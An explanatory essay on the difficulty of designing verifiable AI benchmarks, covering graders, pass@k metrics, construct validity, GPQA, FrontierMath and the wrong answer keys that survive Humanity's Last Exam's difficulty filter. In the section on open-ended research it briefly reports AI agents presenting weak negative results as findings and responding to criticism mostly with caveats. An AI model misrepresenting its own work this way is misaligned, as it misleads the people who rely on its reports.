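# Why verifiable benchmarks for AI are difficult to design

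## What a verifiable benchmark is and what it must satisfy

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Most current benchmarks test large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, and developers usually publish a table of scores when they release a new model. A benchmark is verifiable if a program can mark every response right or wrong without human judgment. This is possible for arithmetic but mostly not for literary criticism.

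Verifiable benchmarks are difficult to make well, even though collecting questions, writing down the answers and counting the matches may seem simple. Well-known benchmarks have contained wrong answers, marked correct responses as wrong, and leaked into models' training data. Even a carefully made benchmark may stop distinguishing the leading models within a year or two, because they all score near the top. Some of these problems come from carelessness, but the rest arise because the qualities that make a question checkable tend to conflict with those that make it hard or interesting.

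### Items, keys, graders and scores

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. The answer key holds the reference answer to each item, the grader is the program or model that decides whether a response is correct, and the score is usually the share of items answered correctly. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup of dataset, answer key and grading as standard in machine learning. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition that also requires researchers to have taken up the dataset and its metric as a shared way of comparing methods, so a question set that only its author runs does not yet qualify.

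*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions in over a hundred subjects. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a short written answer. The organisers admitted only questions that leading models of the time had failed to answer correctly.

Hummingbirds have a small paired bone within the tendon of a tail muscle, and one of the sample questions is how many paired tendons this bone supports. The question ends with "Answer with a number." The model under test is also instructed to give an explanation, an answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Suppose it writes a paragraph of anatomy, then "four", then 80%.

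The response now goes to the grader, which for HLE is another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) give the grader's instructions in full in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The grader receives the question, the response and the key, then extracts the final answer and decides whether it matches the key, allowing a small margin on numerical problems. It may not try to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. For example, if the key were 4, "four" would match and the item would score one. An answer that doesn't match scores zero.

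The explanation is not scored, so a correct number reached through faulty anatomy gets full credit, as does a lucky guess. On HLE, as on most benchmarks, an answer of "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* criticises this practice. The confidence figure is used in a separate statistic. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 2.7% on the set of 2,500 items, or about 68 correct answers.

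### Several attempts at the same item

Language models produce their output partly at random, so a model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often run each item k times and report either mean@k, the average accuracy over the k attempts, or pass@k, the share of items the model solves at least once.

Take a benchmark of five items and a model that makes four attempts at each:

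| Item | Correct attempts out of 4 | Contribution to mean@4 | Contribution to pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 35% | 60% |

The same twenty responses give 35% or 60%. They also give estimates for smaller k. If a model made n attempts at an item and c were correct, the chance that k of them chosen at random include a correct one is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 2 this gives 1, 5/6 and 1/2 for items A, B and C, and a pass@2 of about 47%.

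Mean@k estimates how often a user who asks once gets a correct answer. Pass@k is more relevant if the user can recognise a correct attempt among the failures, as a programmer with a good test suite can. However, guessing inflates pass@k. On multiple-choice items with five options, random guessing scores 20% on average, but ten guesses per item bring pass@10 to about 89%.

### Ways of checking a response

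Graders differ in how much judgement they call for. Roughly from least to most:

1. Exact match. A program compares the response with the key character by character. This suits the letter of a multiple-choice option, but it would reject "4.0" where the key has "4".
2. Symbolic or numeric comparison. A program works out whether two expressions have the same value, so that 1/2, 2/4 and 0.5 all pass. Someone has to decide how much rounding to allow.
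3. Running tests. For a programming task, the grader executes the model's code and checks what it does.
4. A formal proof checker. Software such as Lean checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. The proof must be in a formal language, and so must the theorem, which means that a person has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended one. Marro and colleagues make the same point about formal tools generally.
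5. An LLM judge, which is a language model acting as the grader. It can compare a response with a key, as on HLE, or go through a rubric, a list of points that a good response should contain.
6. Human graders. At the International Mathematical Olympiad two judges mark every proof, with detailed rubrics that they revise as unforeseen solutions turn up.

The first five can run without a person looking at each response. People still exercise judgement earlier, when they write the key, the tests or the rubric.

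Some benchmarks need LLM judges because a correct answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. HLE calls its short-answer items "exact-match", but it uses an LLM judge to grade them because a fraction and a decimal may express the same answer. Some contributors narrowed the range of possible answers in advance. For example, one chemistry item specifies the notation the model must use to name each reaction step.

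Specialists disagree about how far to trust LLM judges. On a podcast from the research organisation Epoch AI, the engineer Tom Adamczewski said he wanted people to work out how to use them well. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, called them a tempting middle ground that he was not sure he believed in, and saw more promise in plain algorithms and human graders.

The best-known benchmark marked by tests is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024 after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. Each task gives the model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it stood before the repair, and the model has to fix the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of hidden tests, all of which the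 model's change must pass. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after, so they catch a repair that breaks something else. The same paper withdrew OpenAI's support for the benchmark because of faulty tests and leaked solutions.

Any grader can make two kinds of error. It can mark a correct response wrong, which is a false rejection, or mark a response correct when the model did not properly do the task, which is a false acceptance. OpenAI wants tests that would prevent false rejections by ignoring unimportant details of how a programmer solved the problem, and would prevent false acceptances by withstanding shortcuts. Loosening a test to avoid false rejections can easily lead to false acceptances.

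### Why developers want automatic checking

A specialist who needed five minutes to mark each response would take more than 200 hours to grade one model's answers to HLE, and would have to start again for the next model. A program can grade them the same day. Phan and colleagues say multiple-choice and short-answer questions are popular because they are objective and easy to score in bulk. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, advises customers to choose many questions with slightly less reliable automatic grading over a few that people grade carefully by hand. This advice holds as long as the grader's errors are random, since random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but adding questions does not help if the grader always rejects the same kind of correct answer.

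Automatic marking should also let different laboratories repeat a measurement and compare their results, but this is harder in practice. Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks and found that most did not make their results easy to replicate. The scores on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page are based on 484 of the 500 items, those that Epoch had validated on its own infrastructure. In February 2026 Epoch also substantially upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands, so its later scores reflect a different set-up from its earlier ones. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide in 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on the grounds that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

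Automatic graders can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training process strengthens the behaviour that earned high marks. An automatic grader can mark millions of these attempts without human help, which makes checkable tasks valuable to developers but also complicates measurement. Burnham pointed out on the Epoch AI podcast that a higher score on a hidden benchmark might show a general improvement, or might only mean that somebody at the laboratory had bought a similar training environment.

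### Four demands on an item

A useful benchmark item must be hard enough that current models fail it at least some of the time, or it cannot distinguish between the best ones. It needs one well-defined answer, and people must be able to write and check the item with reasonable effort. Success on it should also relate to something worth knowing.

A benchmark can often meet three of these requirements easily. Burnham mentioned counting the letter r in "strawberry", which models were notorious for getting wrong. Anyone can write a hundred such questions, each with one correct answer, but a high score would reveal little beyond skill at counting letters. Primary school word problems are easy to write and test a skill worth knowing about, but models no longer fail them. A request for a good short story is also easy to write, but it has no single correct answer.

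Unsolved research problems in mathematics take too much effort to turn into a benchmark. Epoch collects them for FrontierMath: Open Problems, and each contributor also writes a program to verify solutions. According to Burnham, the bottleneck is thinking of a problem at all, since it must be unsolved and interesting, and a program must be able to check its solution. He called these constraints "somewhat unnatural".

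Benchmarks have taken more effort to build as models have improved. Marro and colleagues describe how mathematics benchmarks moved in about five years from primary-school arithmetic to competition problems and then to research questions that take an expert days. Each generation needed more specialised authors and more work to verify, and each saturated sooner than the last. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Marro and colleagues expect that people will eventually be unable to write and check such problems.

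Benchmark designers can save labour by using an answer key that already exists. In MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with the evaluation organisation METR, the key is an existing program. The model receives the program's documentation and a copy it can run but whose source code it cannot read, and must write a new program that behaves identically. The tasks can in principle range from ten lines of code to millions. Adamczewski had expected the benchmark to be very hard, but models mastered many of the early tasks while he was still building it. He thought the precise specification needed for grading also helped the models, because they could check their output against it to measure their progress and find mistakes.

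An invented item shows how the demands conflict. In a town where nobody is immune, each person with a certain infection passes it to three others on average. What share of the town must be immune before the infection can no longer spread? The answer is two thirds, because only one of the three contacts can then catch it. The item takes a minute to write, but current models solve it easily.

So the writer makes the question longer: "Half the town has received a vaccine that is 80% effective. What share of the town will have caught the infection by the time it dies out?" The standard epidemic equations give two answers, depending on what "80% effective" means. If the vaccine fully protects four in five recipients and does nothing for the fifth, the infection reaches about 44% of the town. If it reduces each recipient's risk at every exposure by 80%, the figure is about 54%. Epidemiologists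 use both kinds of vaccine model. An AI model that chooses the meaning the writer didn't intend scores zero, and the writer may mistake the ambiguity for difficulty. Another sentence can specify the meaning, but the question then needs one more to say whether vaccinated people who fall ill are as infectious as unvaccinated people who do.

If the writer removes every ambiguity and asks for a whole-number percentage, grading becomes trivial. But a health officer in that town would want to know which kind of protection the trial data support and who should get the remaining doses. The question already specifies the first and omits the second, leaving only an equation that a few lines of code can solve.

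## Choosing what to measure when the answer must be checkable

A benchmark made of a hundred questions like the one about the half-vaccinated town might be called a test of epidemiological reasoning. A model that scored 95% on it would be good at solving epidemic equations. Whether the score also shows that the model could help a health officer depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability people take it to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs in this sense.

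### From an ability to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how benchmark designers get from an ability to a conclusion about a model. Designers start with a phenomenon, the ability they want to know about. They choose a task to represent it and a metric to score the task, and then they or their readers make a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems briefly, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

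A task may test abilities other than the one its designers want to measure. A GSM8K problem requires reading, logic and arithmetic, so a wrong answer can come from a failure in any of them, and the score doesn't show which. GSM8K's creators knew this and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer to change the benchmark itself, for example by letting models answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 − 5 and having the grader calculate the result. Otherwise, two laboratories can report different scores only because one gave its model a calculator.

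The items are also a small sample of what the ability covers. AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that success on AIME would not predict success with larger numbers, which give language models trouble.

Metrics can add requirements beyond the task being tested. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined require answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. A model that works out the right answer but leaves out a bracket can fail the item.

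Someone then has to say what the score means. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on primary-school mathematics, although leaked questions have probably raised scores. They want more clarity when people use those scores to make claims about "logical reasoning". Such claims can have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk and therefore face stricter rules, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies.

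Statistics can test part of the chain. Suppose that model i has a mathematical ability θᵢ that nobody can observe. The simplest description of its score on benchmark j is

xᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is the average score on the benchmark, λⱼ is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and εᵢⱼ covers everything else, including luck and the quirks of particular items. If the scores and the ability have a standard deviation of one and the errors are independent, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their λs. Two mathematics benchmarks with λ = 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.64. A much lower figure would suggest that at least one of them mostly measures something else.

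Agreement between tests of the same ability is called convergent validity. A good test should also have discriminant validity, meaning it correlates less with tests of other abilities. Discriminant validity is harder to achieve with language models because a better model tends to be better at almost everything. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks rise strongly with general capability. If so, a developer could pass off a more capable model as a safer one.

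However, among the best models, the leader in one ability is not always the leader in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on the matching index for software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A buyer who chose a programming assistant by mathematics scores alone would have picked GPT-6 Astra, the weaker of the two on software engineering.

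### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also examined how carefully researchers handle these steps. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Twenty-nine specialists read those papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, a specialist answered 21 questions about the phenomenon, task, metric and claims.

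| Feature | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Reuses data from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Scores by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Uses an LLM judge, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Uses human ratings, at least in part | 13.0% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
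| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Even a definition does not settle what a benchmark measures. Of the papers that gave one, 47.8% defined something whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". Nearly all the papers had at least one weakness, and more than a quarter chose at least some of their test items simply because the data were at hand.

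These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some of the most quoted. And a benchmark can measure its target well even if its authors never argued that it does, so the 46.6% missing from the last row are not necessarily bad benchmarks.

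The widespread use of exact matching may help explain why so few benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, although the review did not test this. Little real work produces a string that a program can compare with an answer key. Bean and colleagues' example of a complete real-world task is an exception. The model receives a request in plain English and the layout of a database, then writes a query to retrieve the data, and a program can check the result.

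### Content that suits an answer key

Mathematicians spend much of their time on proofs, but until recently most mathematics benchmarks required numerical answers, which affects the kinds of problems they include. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by someone who has helped select problems for competitions with numerical answers, reports that creative problems are "surprisingly hard" to make in this format and that other problem writers agree. Such problems are possible in theory, but in practice the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar ones, and the difficulty is getting the calculation right in the twelve minutes available. Problems that require proofs usually need more complex ideas.

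A test with a fixed metric leaves out most of the judgement that research requires. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the main automatically scored tests of AI research. In MLE-Bench, agents enter 75 past data-science competitions, and in RE-Bench they work on seven machine-learning engineering problems. In both, someone else has already chosen the number the agent should improve. Researchers normally have to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question, and recognise when an approach has failed and they should start again. HLE also excluded open-ended questions.

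Everyday requests are hard to turn into benchmark tasks because they are vague. A manager who asks for "something on our options in Spain" may not yet know whether that means a page or a study, or which options are realistic, and a good employee helps settle these questions. No answer key can cover every acceptable result, so a benchmark designer writes a complete brief and attaches the documents. Even GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks with human graders, works this way. The model still has to do the analysis, but it doesn't have to find out what the manager wants because the designer has already decided that.

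### GPQA

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field answered only 34% correctly, though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web.

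Guessing accounts for part of any such score. If a test taker knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among the four options for the rest, the expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (4s − 1)/3. On this simple assumption, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%.

Developers usually report GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if two independent specialists answered it correctly and most of the outsiders got it wrong. This is a sensible way to find hard questions with correct answers, but it also removes any question on which competent specialists disagree. Some of those questions are bad, but others may concern matters the field has not settled, which are much of what scientists work on. Because of the filter, a model's Diamond score is also not comparable with the specialists' 65% accuracy, which comes from the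 full set.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. By November 2025 Anthropic was reporting 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, under the label "graduate-level reasoning". Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, objects to that label. The questions cover three subjects, and picking one of four options does not necessarily involve reasoning, since a model may recall the answer or rule out the other three. Reuel notes that people could use the same score to argue that the model reasons like a graduate student, that it can write their research paper, or that it can help with school homework, and that each claim would need different evidence. GPQA's creators wanted material for studying scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems on questions they cannot answer themselves. Because that research depends on the gap between specialists and outsiders,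 the questions did not need to cover graduate science evenly.

Reuel's objection applies more to the label than to the benchmark, since GPQA proved durable. On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham contrasted it with some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks that models mastered as soon as OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. GPQA scores jumped as well, but by his reckoning the benchmark was not really saturated until the winter of 2025, two years after it appeared. He credits the expensive process in which specialists reviewed and attempted one another's questions.

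### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* is part of a benchmark of original mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The benchmark has contained 338 problems since a large correction in June 2026. The 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and the 43 in Tier 4 are at research level.

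The model can reason at length and run its own Python code. It then submits a short Python function that takes no input and returns, within 30 seconds, the answer, usually a whole number or a symbolic expression. A program can compare that answer with the answer key without judging its wording.

On FrontierMath, as on HLE, a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, so the scoring doesn't discourage guessing. But the answers are often too large or complicated to guess by luck. One sample problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* had the answer 281718171540 before Epoch corrected the problem's wording. A model that guessed at random would score 25% on GPQA and almost nothing on problems like this.

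A correct answer isn't evidence of a proof, even if nobody could have guessed it. A much easier problem than any in FrontierMath shows why. Suppose 100 points on a circle are joined in every possible pair by straight lines, and no three lines cross at the same place inside the circle. Into how many regions do the lines cut the disc? With one to five points the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, but six points give 31, so the number doesn't keep doubling. A model could fit a polynomial of degree four to the first five counts and confirm by counting that it gives the right number for six points. At 100 points the polynomial gives 3,926,176, which is correct. The model would get full marks without establishing why a polynomial fits or whether it continues to fit, and a mathematician would not accept this as a solution.

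Mathematicians often find a result by spotting a pattern and prove it afterwards, so spotting the pattern is a real skill, but FrontierMath doesn't test whether a model can prove the result. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a later Epoch set that does, with 68 open problems that a model has to prove or disprove in the formal language Lean.

Scores on Tier 4 have risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an earlier round in which GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in one run and eight in two runs combined, for a pass@2 of 17%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the corrected version, which leaves about one problem unsolved.

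GPT-6 Astra is strong evidence that skill at finding answers and skill at real mathematics have improved together, because it had already helped to solve long-standing open problems by the time of its release. FrontierMath scores alone could not have established this, since a model that was good at calculating and extrapolating but hopeless at proofs might have earned many of the same points.

### How much a score tells a user

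Burnham and Adamczewski disagree about what people should conclude from results like these. In the Epoch podcast, Burnham defends the modest conclusion that a model which does well on GPQA can answer other self-contained science questions at graduate level, including ones that require specialist knowledge. He thinks that inference is safe unless there was outright cheating. GPQA does not measure how much this ability helps a working scientist, or a biologist who strays into chemistry. Designers should therefore choose tasks that people already care about, so that readers have little need to generalise. He gives the example of FrontierMath: Open Problems, where some mathematician would value each solution for its own sake.

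Adamczewski accepts most of this but asks how similar a task has to be before the inference holds. People will always want to generalise somewhat, and nobody can say how far is too far. Designers also keep building benchmarks to capture something broad, models do well on them, and the practical benefit falls short. He thinks this has happened too regularly to blame on careless readers. Had someone told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than were visible when models scored about 50%, though he concedes that he was naive. He suggests that fitting long, messy real-world work into a form that a benchmark can score may be inherently difficult.

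In reply, Burnham says that people expected too much and that the effects have been large anyway, given how much money investors and customers have put into AI. He brings up Winograd schemas, an older test in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. For instance, a reader needs to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Models' mastery of the test was a sign that computers could now handle ordinary language, though the world did not change overnight. Burnham thinks this ability would have been among the major technologies of the decade even if progress had stopped around GPT-4. Adamczewski doubts that AI would have had much impact if progress had stopped when it could solve Winograd schemas.

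If the problem is that people read too much into scores, designers can fix it with better-chosen tasks and more careful descriptions. But if Adamczewski is right, readers should discount every new score in advance, because the tasks that fit into a benchmark are systematically easier for AI than the work they represent. A plausible reason is that developers also use automatic graders for training, so the abilities that are easiest to test are also the easiest to improve.

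Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six were the models at the top of Epoch's general index of benchmark scores. This fits Adamczewski's expectation, though all the tasks came from a single research organisation. Burnham could fairly answer that a high score on an index of mostly self-contained tasks doesn't imply that a model would be a competent colleague. He also mentions that coding agents, by contrast, have become useful for many jobs that don't resemble any benchmark, possibly because developers trained them on far more kinds of task than outsiders can see.

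### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, believe there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are mainly concerned with forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research, because most of the evidence for these forecasts comes from tasks with an automatic grader.

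They rely on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

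The agents did all the engineering without help. Their research plans resembled those of the human authors, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had nearly all the same problems.

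Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the submissions and had their own ideas about how to answer the question. Bias alone is unlikely to explain such low marks. But the marks come from a single point in time, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Showing that the difference is *growing* would require at least two measurements. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise regularly.

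Other results from autumn 2026 partly support them. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents, each of which wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. Under the strictest scoring, which requires a paper to meet every condition, almost all of the 135 papers got zero, partly because 128 of them lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan dated before the experiments. The newer models did better on the research integrity conditions. GPT-6 Astra met all of these in 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so performance on open-ended work is improving too.

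In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The result is easy to check by measuring how much the technique improves a model, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human researchers' gain. This suggests that the lack of an answer key is only part of what makes open-ended work hard for agents. Here they had to find an idea that nobody had described to them, whereas an agent in MirrorCode works from a precise specification.

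Some evidence suggests that models are also catching up on research judgement. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) mentions analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. The paper's own test, SnyderBench, compares models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

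## Writing questions that current models fail

By 2024 the best language models scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that had been hard for earlier models. The Center for AI Safety, which had developed MMLU, joined the data company Scale AI to build a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They asked experts for questions, tried each one on several leading models before any reviewer saw it, and rejected those the models answered correctly. A difficulty filter like this keeps the first scores low, as intended, but it also changes the mix of questions in ways that make the scores harder to interpret.

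### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* offered $500,000 in prizes for questions submitted by 1 November 2024: $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors with accepted questions could also become co-authors of the resulting paper, with those who had more questions accepted listed higher. CAIS preferred contributors who were at least doctoral students or had five years' experience in a technical job, because undergraduates' questions had tended to be too easy. Its rule of thumb was that a question was probably too easy if a randomly selected undergraduate could understand it.

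Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions to HLE, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Each contributor entered a question, its answer and a detailed solution on a website, which then tested the question on the models. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. The mathematician Cesare Giulio Ardito, two of whose questions are in HLE, recalls in the blog post *Humanity's last exam* (2025) that each question went first to three basic models, and to two more advanced models only if all three had failed.

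An exact-match question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Elsewhere the same paper gives a different rule for multiple choice, that the models on average had to do worse than random guessing. If one of four models answers a five-option question correctly, the question passes under the first rule but fails under the second, because the models' average is 25% and guessing would be expected to give 20%.

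*Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) is an economist's account of contributing to the benchmark. Several models would often get a question wrong, but another would answer it correctly, which ruled the question out.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts at getting a question past the models | over 70,000 |
| Questions that passed and went to human reviewers | about 13,000 |
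| Candidates after the first round of review | 6,000 |
| Questions at the first public release | 3,000 |
| Public questions after corrections | 2,500 |

The figure for the first release comes from Scale AI. The organisers also kept a private set of questions to check whether models had memorised the public ones.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, one to three of them scored each question and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and a group of reviewers who had done well in the first chose the best questions. The instructions that Phan and colleagues reproduce give the average review time as three to five minutes. Reviewers had to check whether the answer made sense as a possible response, but they did not have to verify each solution in full or solve a question that would take more than five minutes.

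A full check would have taken much more work. Reviewing 13,000 questions once takes about 1,100 hours at five minutes each and 13,000 hours at an hour each, and many of the questions were so specialised that few people could have checked them in an hour. The organisers therefore relied partly on the public to find mistakes after the release, and paid for reports of major errors until March 2025. They also looked for questions that models could answer only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

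### Wrong keys get through

A question with a wrong answer key almost always passes a difficulty filter. Suppose the key is 12 and the true answer is 15. A model that solves the problem will answer 15, and a model that makes a mistake will probably give some number other than 12, so neither matches the key. The writer then sees on the website that leading models have failed the question, which is the result anyone hoping for a prize wants. Careful writers may still read the models' responses and find their own mistakes. Ardito found three cases where a model had a better answer than the one he had in mind.

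About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts, or 18.6%, passed the filter. If 3% of the 70,000 had a wrong key and all of these passed, then roughly 2,100 of the questions that went to reviewers, or 16%, had wrong keys. If 5% had a wrong key, the share after the filter would be 27%. In general, if a share e of the questions have wrong keys and all of these pass, wrong keys make up e/p of the questions that remain, where p is the share of all questions that pass.

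The problem gets worse as models improve, because better models remove more of the sound questions and leave the wrong keys behind:

| Share of sound questions that the models fail | Wrong keys after the filter, if 3% before | Wrong keys after the filter, if 5% before |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 10% |
| 15% | 17% | 26% |
| 5% | 38% | 51% |
| 1% | 76% | 84% |

If models can solve 99% of the sound questions in a field, a question they all fail is more likely to have a wrong answer key than to be hard.

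The figures for HLE are only an illustration. They are calculated as if every attempt were a separate question, although some contributors probably tried several versions of the same one. If there were two attempts per question on average, 37% of 35,000 questions passed, and an initial error rate of 3% would have risen to 8% rather than 16%. The calculation also leaves out the later review. If reviewers were half as likely to keep a question with a wrong answer key as one with a correct key, the 16% would fall to about 9%. The error rate before the filter is also unknown. The organisers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set, which is compatible with these numbers but also with many others.

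Mistakes in grading have a similar effect. Phan and colleagues told reviewers to check that the models had actually failed, because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected correct answers. Some questions also passed the filter only because they were hard to read. Models often solved them once somebody had tidied up the mathematical notation or converted an image into text.

Ambiguous questions, like the one about the half-vaccinated town, pass less reliably than questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose six models can all do the calculation and each has an even chance of choosing the writer's interpretation. If they choose independently, all six will miss it only once in 64 tries on average. But models often favour the same interpretation, and if the writer meant the other one, all six will fail.

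Experiments on older models support the general point. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models separately to filter four existing datasets. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions and removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right.

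Two of the datasets consist of pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Five people had labelled each pair, so the researchers could measure how much they agreed. The majority label served as the answer key. Agreement was very high on the pairs the filter removed first. It was lower on the pairs that remained, and it fell further when the researchers used a stronger model as the filter.

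Low agreement doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving pairs had wrong labels, were ambiguous, or were difficult enough for careless people to get wrong. They point out that such pairs can be worth keeping if the scoring accounts for disagreement, for example by asking models to predict how people's answers will divide. A benchmark that accepts only one answer can't account for disagreement.

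### Obscure facts and trick questions

A question can be hard because it takes a lot of reasoning, or because it depends on something that rarely appears in the training data. The second kind is often easier to write, and a difficulty filter treats both the same.

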